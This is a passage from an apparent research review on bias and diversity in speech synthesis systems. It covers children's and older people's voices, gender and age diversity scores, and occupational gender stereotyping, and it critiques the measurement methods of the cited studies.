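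The test included no younger adults, so there is no baseline for judging whether a similarity of 0.56 or 0.61 is poor. Younger adults might score 0.75 under the same protocol, or they might score 0.56 too. The children's higher scores also don't show that VITS copies children's voices better than older people's, because an encoder trained on adults may give high similarity scores to any two children's voices.

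### Changing the apparent age of a voice

Children who speak through a communication device also need a voice that ages with them, because one that suits them at five will sound too young a few years later. Khan and colleagues wanted to age a synthetic voice without new recordings. They modified FastPitch, a TTS model that predicts the pitch of each speech sound before it generates the spectrogram, so that it also predicts the first four formants. A user can then change the formants without changing the rest of the speech.

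The method relies on the tube model, in which the nth formant is

F_n = (2n − 1)c / 4L

Dividing every formant by 1.05 therefore imitates a vocal tract that is 5 percent longer. The model needed varied training data to learn this. After training on 24 hours of one woman's speech, it produced unintelligible speech when the formants were shifted far. The team added speech from 107 VCTK speakers and 1.5 hours of speech from a seven-year-old girl, but could not make two other children's corpora work.

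In the first listening test, 35 people compared pairs of clips that differed only in simulated vocal tract length, which was 5 percent shorter than normal, normal or 5 percent longer. They judged the speaker with the longer tract to be older in 287 of 350 trials (82 percent). The second test varied pitch and formants together, in five steps from a 10 percent shorter tract to a 10 percent longer one. Listeners knew that the unmodified voice was supposed to be 30 years old, and their age estimates rose steadily with tract length.

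Both tests used an adult woman's voice, so they do not show that the method works for children. Khan and colleagues expect it to work better for children, because a child's vocal tract actually grows. They also suspect that the results for adults came partly from the test design, which made listeners pick the older voice even when the speakers might have differed only in size. The longer tracts in the second test came with lower pitch, which fits ageing women but not men over 60.

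The speech also became unintelligible when the formants moved by more than about 20 percent. Raising them by that much simulates shortening a woman's vocal tract from 15 cm to 12.5 cm, which is still much longer than a newborn's 6 to 8 cm. The method is therefore more useful for making a child's voice sound a few years older than for turning an adult's voice into a small child's.

Users of instruction-guided TTS can now describe the age they want in words. This may produce a suitable voice for a ten-year-old, but it does not by itself make that voice sound like an older version of a particular five-year-old.

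### The missing comparison with adults

Few if any published experiments have cloned the voices of small children or older people alongside those of younger adults under the same protocol. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned children's voices from a short clip of each child to train speech recognisers. Their main results are the recognisers' error rates, which do not measure how much a clone sounds like the child.

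A suitable experiment could include people aged 4 to 6, 8 to 10, 20 to 35, 65 to 74 and over 75, with equal numbers of each gender. Everyone would use the same microphone in the same room and repeat short sentences after an adult, so that nobody had to read. If similarity scores varied between speakers about as much as in RVCBench, 40 people per group would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.04. Children's scores may vary more, in which case the experiment would need more children.

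Each system would then clone everyone from references of equal length and speak sentences that the same people had also recorded. The real recordings would give each group its own baseline:

age penalty = (real − clone) for children − (real − clone) for adults

For similarity, "real" is the score for two real recordings of the same person. If children score 0.60 on real recordings and 0.45 on clones, and adults score 0.70 and 0.60, the penalty for children is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The raw gap between children's and adults' clones is 0.15, but 0.10 of it is also present in real recordings and would come from the encoder. The same calculation works for older people.

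Listeners would also have to transcribe the clips, judge whether the clone and the original sounded like the same person, and estimate the speaker's age. If listeners understood every word but thought a five-year-old's clone was a 25-year-old woman, the system would have pronounced the text correctly but failed to copy the voice.

To test whether training data is the cause, researchers could train one model several times on the same number of hours, first with only adults' speech and then with children's or older people's speech replacing some of it. An easier first step would be to repeat the EchoVoices experiment with a third condition, in which they train VITS on an equal amount of Mandarin speech by younger adults before the fine-tuning. If that helped as much as age-matched speech, the benefit would come from having more data, not from the speakers' age.

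## Experiments that request a voice of a given gender or age

With instruction-guided TTS, a user can type "Speak in a child's voice" and get a child's voice without supplying a recording. Because there is no original voice to compare the output with, researchers measure controllability and speaker diversity.

Lin, Dong and colleagues measured both in *Beyond Controllability*, where Qwen3-TTS scored 16.6 for female voices and 28.1 for male voices. Interpreting those scores requires knowing how the measure behaves with real people's voices.

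### How the Vendi Score counts voices

An encoder computes a speaker embedding for each of N clips, and the cosine similarities between all pairs of embeddings form an N × N table, K. The simpler measure of diversity, mean pairwise cosine distance (MPCD), is the average of 1 − K_ij over all pairs of different clips.

The Vendi Score uses the eigenvalues of K / N. These are N numbers, λ₁ to λ_N, that add up to 1 and describe how evenly the clips spread over independent directions in the embedding space:

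Vendi Score = exp( − Σ λ ln λ )

Four clips are enough to show how it works. "Unrelated" here means a similarity of 0.

| Four clips | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | MPCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share one voice | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two unrelated pairs | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

MPCD is less useful for large sets because it levels off early. A set of 240 clips has an MPCD of 0.84 if it contains six unrelated voices with 40 clips each, and only 1 if all 240 voices are unrelated. The Vendi Scores for the same two sets are 6 and 240. Lin, Dong and colleagues therefore use the Vendi Score as their main measure and MPCD as a check.

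### Which encoders can tell many voices from few

Human voices are never completely unrelated, so real Vendi Scores are far lower than the number of speakers, and they depend on the encoder. In *MAD Speech*, Futeral, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024) tested encoders by checking whether the score rose with the number of speakers. They used sets of 200 real recordings, each set containing only one gender and between 5 and 33 speakers. HuBERT, a general speech model, failed this test, with a rank correlation of −0.45 for men and 0.01 for women. An encoder that they had trained to recognise when two clips came from the same recording had a correlation of 1 for both genders.

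Lin, Dong and colleagues adapted this test for 11 speaker encoders. They used LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, with 240 clips per set, 14 speaker counts from 6 to 240, and 100 random sets for each count. The average Vendi Score rose with the number of speakers for every encoder. But for three of them (x-vector and the speaker versions of WavLM and UniSpeech-SAT), it rose by no more than 35 percent between 6 and 240 speakers, and the increase from one count to the next was almost always smaller than the random variation between sets with the same count. The team dropped these three. A rank correlation alone would not have revealed the problem, since x-vector's was 0.94.

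With the eight remaining encoders, increasing the number of speakers 40-fold multiplied the Vendi Score by 2.7 to 6.7, so a moderate gap in scores can correspond to a large gap in the number of voices. The female score for Qwen3-TTS is 59 percent of the male score. If the score grows as a fixed power of the number of speakers, the female set is about as varied as a set with 14 to 36 percent as many speakers as the male set. This estimate is rough because the calibration used smaller sets and adults reading aloud.

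### Seven systems and real speech

The study covers seven open systems: MOSS-VoiceGenerator, Parler-TTS Mini, Parler-TTS Large, Qwen3-TTS, VoxInstruct, CapSpeech-NAR and VoxCPM2. Some can also clone voices, but the study gave them only written descriptions.

In the first experiment, the instruction asked for natural, neutral speech without mentioning gender or age. Each system spoke 30,000 sentences from the English part of Emilia, the corpus of online speech, and the original recordings of those sentences served as the baseline. Speech from all seven systems was less diverse than the real recordings under all eight encoders. MOSS-VoiceGenerator came closest to the recordings' diversity, and VoxCPM2 was the least diverse by a wide margin. Lin, Dong and colleagues also varied the sampling settings of three systems, including settings that make the output more random, but no setting made any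 of the three as diverse as real speech.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Emilia's podcasts, debates and talk shows were recorded in many rooms with many microphones, and speaker embeddings pick up such differences. Stan (2023), in *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, examined six encoders and found that all six encoders' embeddings still carried information about recording conditions, the words spoken and clip length. Using the same sentences for real and synthetic speech removes the effect of the words, but some of the measured variety in the real recordings may still come from differences in equipment. Comparing two requests to the same system avoids most of this problem.

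### Female and male voices

The prompts for the gender experiment included "Speak in a male voice" and "Speak as a male speaker". Each system spoke the same 3,000 sentences for both genders, and every Vendi Score comes from sets of 1,500 clips.

Female voices were less diverse than male voices in five of the seven systems, while male voices were less diverse in Parler-TTS Large and VoxCPM2. Six systems produced the requested gender more than 88 percent of the time for both women and men, but VoxInstruct produced a male-sounding voice for only 77.6 percent of male requests.

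Requesting a particular accent or emotion hardly changed diversity in most systems, so the gender gap is not simply an effect of adding detail to the prompt.

### Girls, boys and older adults

The team then specified both gender and age in each request, using ten wordings for each combination. The table lists the Vendi Score for female voices first, then male voices.

| System | Children | Young adults | Middle-aged | Elderly |
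|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-VoiceGenerator | 27.8 / 43.3 | 36.3 / 46.5 | 40.7 / 47.3 | 40.4 / 48.0 |
| Parler-TTS Large | 36.0 / 35.8 | 36.3 / 36.6 | 35.8 / 35.0 | 36.2 / 36.7 |
| Parler-TTS Mini | 32.0 / 36.1 | 32.1 / 35.9 | 32.4 / 35.1 | 32.3 / 35.7 |
| CapSpeech-NAR | 14.2 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 13.3 | 19.2 / 21.8 | 17.5 / 19.4 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 6.5 / 25.2 | 9.5 / 19.9 | 24.6 / 27.3 | 27.7 / 25.6 |
| VoxInstruct | 13.3 / 21.2 | 12.6 / 17.8 | 12.9 / 18.5 | 13.9 / 20.1 |
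| VoxCPM2 | 31.5 / 38.4 | 28.0 / 19.9 | 23.5 / 21.1 | 36.5 / 30.2 |

The effects of gender and age compounded in only two models, Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-VoiceGenerator. In both, girls' voices were the least diverse and the gender gap was widest among children.

The table also shows that in every system except Parler-TTS Large, girls trail boys by more than women of any age group trail men. VoxInstruct does not meet the team's definition of compounding only because young women score slightly lower than girls. Even VoxCPM2, whose women's voices are more varied than its men's, has less variety among girls than among boys. In Parler-TTS Mini, however, the gap is barely wider among children than among young adults (4.1 against 3.8).

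This difference may arise because the study counts anyone up to 19 as a child. Boys and girls under 12 have the same pitch, but boys' voices change more at puberty. If a system answers some requests for a boy with an eight-year-old's voice and others with a teenager's voice that has already broken, the set will vary more than a set of girls' voices with the same mixture of ages. Researchers could check this by comparing the range of pitch in the two sets.

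### When ignoring a request raises the score

Lin, Dong and colleagues calculate the Vendi Score from all of a system's clips, including those that do not match the request. A system that sometimes produces the wrong kind of voice can therefore score higher than one that always produces the right kind. They also mention MINT-Bench, a test that measures diversity only among the clips that follow the instruction.

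There is a limit to how much this can matter. Suppose a share p of the clips have the wrong gender, and these clips are as varied as the others. The score can rise by at most the factor

1 / ( pᵖ (1 − p)¹⁻ᵖ )

and only reaches this limit if male and female voices have nothing in common. For VoxInstruct's male requests, p is 0.224 and the limit is 1.70. In the experiment that combined gender and age, its male voices outscored its female voices by factors of 1.4 to 1.6. If it disobeyed about as often there, the wrong clips could in principle account for the whole gap. For Qwen3-TTS, p is below 0.12, which gives a limit of 1.44. Its male score is 1.69 times its female score, so disobedience alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

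The effect is probably larger for age, because systems fail to produce the requested age far more often. Every system had its lowest success rate for either children's or elderly voices. In four systems, the classifier labeled fewer than 25 percent of the clips for elderly requests as elderly, which is less than random guessing among four age groups would give. The clips for these requests often had high diversity scores, as expected if the system had produced its usual range of adult voices. By contrast, Qwen3-TTS matched requests for children's voices more often than requests for any other age group, and its children's voices were the least varied.

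### Whether real women's voices also score lower

Female voices could also score lower because the encoders place different women's voices closer together. Lin, Dong and colleagues do not split their real recordings by gender, so they have no baseline to rule this out.

Some research on speaker verification, where software decides whether two recordings come from the same person, supports this explanation. In *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (2021), the similarity threshold at which a system wrongly accepted 1 percent of pairs of different people was about 0.34 for women and 0.30 for men, so the most similar pairs of different women scored higher than the most similar pairs of different men. The thresholds still differed after training on 2,858 speakers of each gender.

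The ECAPA-TDNN encoder that confused female Japanese voice actors far more often than male ones was trained on VoxCeleb, a mainly English corpus. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* reports that the gender gap vanished with an encoder of the same design trained on Japanese voice actors. The cause therefore seems to lie in the training data rather than in women's voices. Lin, Dong and colleagues also used an encoder of this design trained on VoxCeleb.

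In one study, by contrast, Stan tested six encoders on recordings of 24 women and 22 men reading the same Romanian sentences, and five made fewer errors on the women. Lin, Dong and colleagues used encoders of the same types as two of those five, TitaNet and SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN. TitaNet had an error rate of 1.4 percent for women and 2.7 percent for men.

Error rates are only indirect evidence, because they depend both on how similar different people sound and on how consistent each person's voice is. Futeral and colleagues tested women and men separately, but a perfect rank correlation shows only that 33 women score higher than 5 women, not that 33 women score as high as 33 men.

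The results for the seven systems are more informative, because encoders that lowered every female score by a fixed proportion would produce a similar gap in all of them. Instead, the gaps differ in size and direction. In Qwen3-TTS, girls' voices score about a quarter as high as boys', but elderly women's voices score higher than elderly men's. In VoxCPM2, women's voices score higher than men's in all three adult age groups. The same encoders scored every system, so most of this variation must come from the systems. Encoder bias is a more serious concern for small gaps such as the one in Parler-TTS Mini, where female voices score about 10 percent lower.

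Repeating the calibration with 100 real women and 100 real men would give the missing baseline:

adjusted ratio = (synthetic women / synthetic men) / (real women / real men)

If real women scored 90 percent as high as real men, the ratio for Qwen3-TTS would rise from 59 to 66 percent, and the gap in Parler-TTS Mini would almost disappear. Checking this needs no new recordings, because LibriSpeech is public and lists each reader's gender.

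### How accurate the age classifier is

The study's gender and age classifiers both come from one model in the collection described in *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A version built on the speech model WavLM correctly identified the speaker's sex in 97.7 percent of test recordings, which is accurate enough for the gender results. Feng and colleagues caution that the two sex categories fit young children's voices less well.

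Age is much harder to classify. The same version put 67.6 percent of recordings in the right one of three groups: under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60. Lin, Dong and colleagues divided the model's age estimates into four groups, with boundaries at 20, 40 and 60. They report no accuracy for these groups, although they validated the accent classifier they built. Feng and colleagues argue that a voice does not contain enough information to determine an exact age and recommend broad groups, which makes narrow ones risky.

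The classifier's estimates are most doubtful for children. Feng and colleagues trained it on TIMIT, VoxCeleb and Common Voice, none of which is a corpus of children's speech, and they describe their youngest group as 18 to 30. Because the boundary is at 20, a clip that sounds 18 counts as a successful child's voice, even though one of the prompts asks for a child of about eight.

A low success rate for elderly voices may therefore be partly the classifier's fault. If h is the share of clips that really sound elderly, r the share of elderly voices that the classifier recognises, and f the share of younger voices that it wrongly calls elderly, then

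measured rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

Suppose the classifier labels 50 percent of elderly-sounding clips as elderly (r) and 5 percent of other clips as elderly (f). A measured rate of 20 percent would mean that a third of the clips sounded elderly. A system that followed every request for an elderly voice would score only 50 percent. These values are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by running the classifier on recordings of people whose ages they know.

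### What listeners heard

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, used human listeners instead of a classifier. They asked five systems for the voice of a child (aged 4 to 12), a teenager (13 to 19), an adult (20 to 64) or an elderly person (65 and over), with prompts such as "Use a Child's voice". Ten native English speakers in the United States gave the resulting 720 clips 3,597 ratings, about five per clip, each time choosing one of the four ages or "unclear". The ratings are part of a larger collection, E-VOC, which also covers emotion and emphasis.

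The table shows how often listeners heard the requested age, followed by an F1 score for each age group. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often requests for an age succeeded with how often voices heard as that age had been requested at that age.

| System | Correct overall | Child | Teenager | Adult | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 28.9% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
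| Parler-TTS Large | 29.4% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Parler-TTS Mini | 22.7% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| PromptTTS++ | 24.6% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| UniAudio | 21.1% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

When OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts was asked for a child's voice, 7 of 180 listener ratings were "child", 51 were "teenager" and 121 were "adult". When it was asked for an elderly voice, only 5 of 180 ratings were "elderly" and 163 were "adult". Across all four requests, 79 percent of the ratings for this system were "adult".

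Even the better F1 scores are weak evidence of control. If listeners heard every clip from a system as an adult, whatever the request, its F1 score for adults would be

2 × 180 / (180 + 720) = 0.40

This is what gpt-4o-mini-tts achieved. UniAudio could likewise have reached its 0.34 for elderly voices by sounding old in response to many different requests. Lin, Chou and colleagues published a full breakdown of the ratings only for gpt-4o-mini-tts, so we can't tell from the table whether this happened with the other systems.

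The listeners were right on only 59 percent of the check clips, whose answers the team knew, and their agreement beyond chance was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44). With only ten listeners, one unusual listener can shift the results. But errors at this rate cannot easily explain why listeners heard a child in only 4 percent of their ratings of clips for which a child's voice was requested, unless they were far worse at recognising children than other ages.

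*Beyond Controllability* also evaluates two of these systems, Parler-TTS Large and Mini, and finds that their diversity scores hardly changed with the requested age. For Parler-TTS Large, the scores stayed between 35.0 and 36.7 across all eight combinations of gender and age. The listeners' ratings suggest that the scores are similar because the system answers nearly every request with an adult voice. The sets for children and older people would then be as varied as those for adults because they contain the same kinds of voices.

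These results predate some of the systems in *Beyond Controllability*, and no comparable listening test covers Qwen3-TTS or MOSS-VoiceGenerator. Playing their clips to people would show whether the girls' and boys' voices sound like children.

### Prompts that differ only in gender or age words

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TTA-Bench*, compared sound quality instead of diversity. They tested text-to-audio models, which generate any sound from a description, such as a dog barking or a person laughing. For gender, they wrote two versions of each of 50 descriptions of people making sounds, one with a word such as "woman" or "girl" and the other with "man" or "boy". For age, they wrote four versions of each of 25 descriptions. The rest of each description stayed the same, so a difference in quality cannot come from one group having harder scenes.

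People rated the quality of the clips from 1 to 10. The fairness score is the gap between two groups' ratings as a percentage of the higher one, averaged over all pairs of groups:

fairness score = average of 100 × | A(i) − A(j) | / max( A(i), A(j) )

A is a group's quality score, and a result of 0 means the groups have equal quality. The ten models' results ranged from 1.4 (AudioGen) to 21.0 (AudioLDM) for gender and from 3.9 (AudioGen) to 14.9 (Stable Audio Open) for age.

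Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, the score does not show whether women or men got the better audio. Random gaps also cannot cancel out, so even an unbiased model will typically score above zero. For example, suppose a model treats all groups equally and its clips' ratings average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. Its expected fairness score is about 5 with 50 independent clips per gender and about 7 with 25 per age group. Six of the ten models scored below 7 for age. Matched descriptions should reduce this noise somewhat, because a scene that is hard to generate lowers the ratings of all its versions.

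AudioLDM's score of 21 is harder to attribute to chance, but it may have little to do with voices. In a separate test with gender-neutral descriptions, software could not recognise a speaker's gender in 75 percent of AudioLDM's clips. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak speech synthesis.

Matched descriptions would be more informative for instruction-guided TTS, where every clip contains speech. Lin, Dong and colleagues already change only the gender or age words within each sentence frame, and every system speaks the same sentences. Listeners could rate the quality of both clips in each matched pair, and the average signed difference would show which group gets better audio.

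## Experiments that leave the speaker's gender to the system

Users of instruction-guided TTS often describe a role or a mood without mentioning gender. To test which gender the system gives the voice, researchers write prompts or sentences that contain a job or another cue but don't specify gender. They generate many clips for each, use a classifier to label every voice male or female, and compare the share of female voices with a benchmark.

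The design only works if the system can change its voice. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested five speech-to-speech models, which listen to a recording and reply in audio. Each model had one fixed voice, so replying in the same voice to speakers on stereotypically male and female topics is not evidence of fairness. The team also asked the models to state the speaker's gender. The worst model was wrong in 90 percent of cases where the topic's stereotype didn't match the speaker's voice, compared with 2 percent where it did.

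### Choosing a benchmark

Researchers can compare the share of female voices with an even split, with the share of women in the occupation, or with the system's default, which is the share it produces without any cue. Whether they find bias can depend on which comparison they choose. When told to act like an electrician, Parler-TTS Large v1 produced a female voice 62.8 percent of the time. The workforce share in this table is invented.

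| Benchmark | Female share | Verdict on 62.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 13 points too many female voices |
| Workforce | 5% | 58 points too many female voices |
| Default with no style prompt | 75.7% | 13 points too few female voices |

An even split suits a developer who wants users to hear women and men equally often. Workforce shares suit a product meant to depict the world as it is, but they differ between countries and change over time, and a system that matches them repeats any existing imbalance. Comparing output with the system's own default shows how the word "electrician" changes the mix of female and male voices. This comparison comes closest to Lin, Tsai and colleagues' definition of output association equality, a test that a system with only female voices would pass.

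The default and the effect of the job add up to the distance from an even split:

share − 50 = (default − 50) + (share − default)

For the electrician, this gives 12.8 = 25.7 − 12.9. The model has a strong female default, and the job title partly offsets it. Reporting both terms separates a skewed default from an occupational stereotype.

### Occupations in Parler-TTS

Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four versions of Parler-TTS with 109 occupations. They wrote five style prompts for each occupation, such as "Act like a nurse", and combined them with ten everyday sentences for the system to speak. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 500 clips per occupation.

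They measured the default with no style prompt, with four general prompts such as "Act like a person", and with ten sentences about weather and landscapes in place of a style prompt. The table shows the percentage of female voices.

| Style prompt | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 71.4 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| General prompts, average | 81.1 | 72.8 | 10.1 | 32.7 |
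| Landscape sentences, range | 37.4–96.6 | 74.8–93.0 | 7.6–34.2 | 31.6–89.3 |
| Nurse | 99.4 | 99.2 | 76.2 | 97.1 |
| Midwife | 99.4 | 99.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
| Fisherman | 10.4 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 39.1 |
| Electrician | 62.8 | 88.8 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| Manicurist | 61.0 | 52.8 | 19.4 | 63.3 |
| Sheriff | 99.0 | 96.8 | 74.2 | 96.2 |

Nurses and midwives are the clearest cases. All four models gave them far more female voices than they produced without a style prompt, including Mini v0.1, which otherwise used male voices nearly 90 percent of the time. Nannies, receptionists and flight attendants showed the same pattern. The job had no significant effect on emotion or speaking rate.

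Kuan and Lee also describe a consistent male bias for fishermen and electricians, but their percentages don't support this for every model. Mini v1 produced female voices for electricians more often than it did by default. Mini Expresso produced female voices for fishermen 39.1 percent of the time, which is more often than with no style prompt but less often than with the landscape sentences, which averaged about 64 percent. Whether that result counts as a female or a male bias therefore depends on the control prompts.

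Some results contradict the stereotype. Every model gave sheriffs mostly female voices, and both v1 models gave manicurists fewer female voices than the default. Spelling may contribute, since language models split rare words into pieces, and "sheriff" begins with "she" and "manicurist" with "man". Kuan and Lee did not test this explanation.

The landscape sentences show how much the voice's gender can vary for reasons unrelated to jobs. In Large v1, a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains gave 37.4 percent female voices, while one about a brilliant sunset gave 96.6 percent. A job's share should fall outside this range before anyone attributes it to the occupation. Fishermen, butchers (31.0 percent) and barbers (32.6 percent) pass this stricter test in Large v1, but carpenters (40.8 percent) do not.

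Kuan and Lee instead used a chi-square test that treats all clips as independent, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. With 109 occupations, four models and three control groups, there are 1,308 comparisons, of which about 65 would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The largest effects are too big to be due to chance, but many of the smaller ones may be.

### Skewed defaults and model size

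Large v1 gave mostly female voices to all but four occupations. The voices were female for 93.4 percent of chief executives, 94.8 percent of firefighters and 92.2 percent of pilots, none of which are stereotypically female jobs. The model mostly defaults to female voices, and the evidence for stereotyping is that some trades get them far less often. Mini v0.1 defaults to male voices and gave mostly female ones to only twelve occupations, most of which people associate with women.

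The gender balance of the training data does not explain these defaults. Women account for about 44 percent of the training hours for every model, yet with no style prompt the two v1 models produced female voices over 70 percent of the time and Mini v0.1 only 12 percent.

Comparing Large v1 (2.2 billion parameters) with Mini v1 (880 million) is the best test of the effect of model size, because both were trained on the same 45,000 hours of speech. The larger model had a much lower female share for fishermen, butchers and barbers, but a higher one for mechanics (58.8 against 52.4 percent) and soldiers (73.2 against 45.2 percent). A larger model therefore does not always stereotype more. Mini v0.1 has as many parameters as Mini v1 but was trained on only 10,500 hours, so differences between those two are not due to size.

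Kuan and Lee conclude that Mini v0.1 often has a stronger female bias for jobs associated with women, but this depends on how they measure bias. For nurses, the female share rose by 64 percentage points in Mini v0.1, from 12.2 to 76.2 percent, while Large v1 started so high that it could rise by only 24 points. Measured in odds (the number of female voices per male voice), the increase was 23-fold in Mini v0.1 and about 53-fold in Large v1. The 53-fold figure is uncertain because it rests on only three male clips, but it shows that a model can look less biased in percentage points because its female share was already high.

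### Occupations in the spoken text

Bark, a TTS system from Suno, picks a voice based on the text if the user supplies no speaker. Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025), in *Who Gets the Mic?*, gave it 26 first-person sentences, each about a different profession, and generated ten clips of each. One began "I work as a developer." They also tested 60 words that people associate with women or men, such as "corset" and "mustache".

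Bark responds to gender cues in the text. When the speaker introduced herself with a woman's name, such as Anna, Bark used a female voice 80 percent of the time. With men's names, it used a male voice 89 percent of the time. Tests that used a preset voice to skip the system's first stage indicated that Bark infers gender when it converts text into speech tokens.

Professions had no such effect. The share of female voices was around 60 percent for jobs stereotyped as female and for those stereotyped as male. It averaged 65 percent for female-associated words and 50 percent for male-associated ones, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Some of these words, such as "housewife" and "guy", refer to a specific gender, so a matching voice does not reflect a stereotype. Bark's consistent use of female voices for "fussy" and "prissy" is more troubling because both words are criticisms.

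Puhach and colleagues describe a profession as leaning towards one gender if at least 70 percent of its clips have a voice of that gender. Eight of the 26 professions leaned female and one leaned male. But each profession had only ten clips, so chance could produce this result. If every profession had a true female share of 60 percent, about ten would reach 70 percent female, and one or two would fall to 30 percent or lower.

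In a second run, six professions leaned female again: analyst, chief executive, cook, hairdresser, librarian and teacher. Three of these are stereotypically male. "Mechanic" leaned male again. If the second run was the same size, this would happen by chance to at least one profession less than one time in ten. Puhach and colleagues conclude that Bark has some inclinations but no systematic bias, and their data support this.

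Bark's default share of female voices is harder to determine. A standard reading passage produced 29 percent female voices, while a statistical model based on several tests estimated the neutral share at 46 percent. The sentences about professions produced more female voices than either figure, regardless of the job. First-person sentences may produce more female voices than encyclopedia-style text, so the fairest comparison for a sentence about one profession is the same sentence with another profession.

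Several differences could explain why Parler-TTS showed occupational effects and Bark did not. Parler-TTS received prompts such as "Act like a nurse" as instructions about the voice, whereas Bark received sentences such as "I work as a nurse" as text to read aloud. Parler-TTS learned to match voices to written descriptions, so any description may affect the voice it produces. The Bark sentences also often mention a second person's job. Puhach and colleagues adapted them from a dataset that pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, so the two cues may partly cancel out.

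Sample size also matters, but it can't explain the whole difference. If half of the 26 professions were stereotypically female, each group had about 130 clips, enough to detect a gap of roughly 15 to 20 points. The gap between nurses and fishermen in Large v1 was 89 points. Giving Parler-TTS the Bark sentences with no style prompt would show whether the difference comes from the system or from the position of the cue.

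### Combining occupation, status and personality

Real prompts often describe more than a job. In *The Binding Effect*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined occupations with words for social status and personality. They tested VoxInstruct, PromptTTS++ and two sizes of Parler-TTS, and used an even gender split as their benchmark.

They first tested 69 descriptions separately: 27 occupations, 40 personality traits, one description of high status and one of low status. They generated 100 clips for each description by combining ten prompt wordings with ten neutral sentences. They then chose the two occupations and two traits that leaned most towards each gender and combined them with each other and with the two levels of status. This gave 32 pairs and 32 three-way combinations, again with 100 clips each.

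The results for occupations alone distinguish a skewed default from a stereotype. VoxInstruct produced about 73 percent female voices for the female-leaning occupations and 70 percent for the male-leaning ones, so the occupation hardly affected the voice's gender. For PromptTTS++, the corresponding figures were 100 and 3 percent. Chen and colleagues sorted the occupations by the voices that the systems produced, which makes some gap inevitable, but chance cannot explain one this large.

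Prompt wording also matters here. In this experiment, the large Parler-TTS model gave electricians a female voice 86 percent of the time, and the small one did so 63 percent of the time. Kuan and Lee found 62.8 percent for Large v1 and 88.8 percent for Mini v1. If both teams used the same versions, a change of wording was enough to reverse which model used female voices more often.

PromptTTS++ also has the clearest effects of combining cues. This table gives the percentage of female voices for its female-leaning occupations.

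| Personality | No status given | High status | Low status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 100 | 40 | 69 |
| Female-leaning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male-leaning | 100 | 17 | 100 |

When status was not mentioned, adding a male-leaning trait did not change the share of female voices. The trait raised that share from 69 to 100 percent when combined with low status, but lowered it from 40 to 17 percent when combined with high status. In the team's main example, "nurse" produced 99 percent female voices and a high-status, reckless nurse produced 17 percent, a difference that an audit of job titles alone would not detect.

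Chen and colleagues describe the pattern as a veto, in which male-leaning cues override the occupation. This description is too general, because the same male-leaning traits did not override the occupation in two of the three columns. Low status, a male-leaning occupation and a male-leaning trait each gave at most 12 percent female voices, but together they unexpectedly gave 64 percent.

To measure such effects, the team converted each female share P to log-odds, which are 0 at an even split:

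L = ln( P / (1 − P) )

interaction = L(both cues) − L(first cue) − L(second cue)

An interaction of 0 is supposed to mean that the cues act independently. This is only true if the system's default is an even split. Suppose that its default has log-odds d and that two cues add a and b. Each cue alone gives d + a or d + b, and both together give d + a + b. The interaction is then

(d + a + b) − (d + a) − (d + b) = −d

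A system with a female default will therefore have a negative interaction even if its cues are independent. With the 75.7 percent default that Kuan and Lee found for Large v1, the interaction would be −1.1.

Shares near 0 or 100 percent cause a larger problem, because log-odds become extreme there and are infinite at exactly 0 and 100 percent. The published interactions are consistent with replacing 0 with 1 percent and 100 with 99 percent. For example, high status and male-leaning occupations each gave almost no female voices in PromptTTS++, but together they gave 20 percent, for an interaction of 7.8. If the team had replaced 0 with 0.1 percent, the interaction would have been 12.4. The raw percentages are therefore more reliable than the interaction scores.

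This also affects the team's explanation for Parler-TTS. When they added a female-leaning trait to a female-leaning occupation, the interaction was −6.8 in the large model and −7.7 in the small one. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which the female share was already so high that more cues could not raise it. But in the large model, the share fell from about 99 to 92 percent, and a ceiling cannot explain a fall.

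The effects of status are also less certain than those of occupation because only one description represents each status level, and other wording might give different results. The high-status description produced female voices more often than the low-status one in VoxInstruct (72 versus 37 percent) and in the large Parler-TTS model (83 versus 25 percent), contrary to the usual stereotype.

### Text encoders and training data as causes

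Before a system generates speech, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on large amounts of text, which may contain gender stereotypes. Chen and colleagues measured whether each encoder places a description closer to female or male words. In this table, a higher encoder score means a stronger association with female words.

| Encoder or system | Female-leaning jobs | Mixed jobs | Male-leaning jobs |
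|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, score | 1.67 | −0.48 | −1.71 |
| PromptTTS++, female voices | 100% | 45% | 3% |
| Flan-T5, score | 1.65 | 0.45 | 4.16 |
| Parler-TTS large, female voices | 99% | 98% | 77% |
| mT5, score | 0.58 | −0.90 | 0.36 |
| VoxInstruct, female voices | 73% | 71% | 70% |

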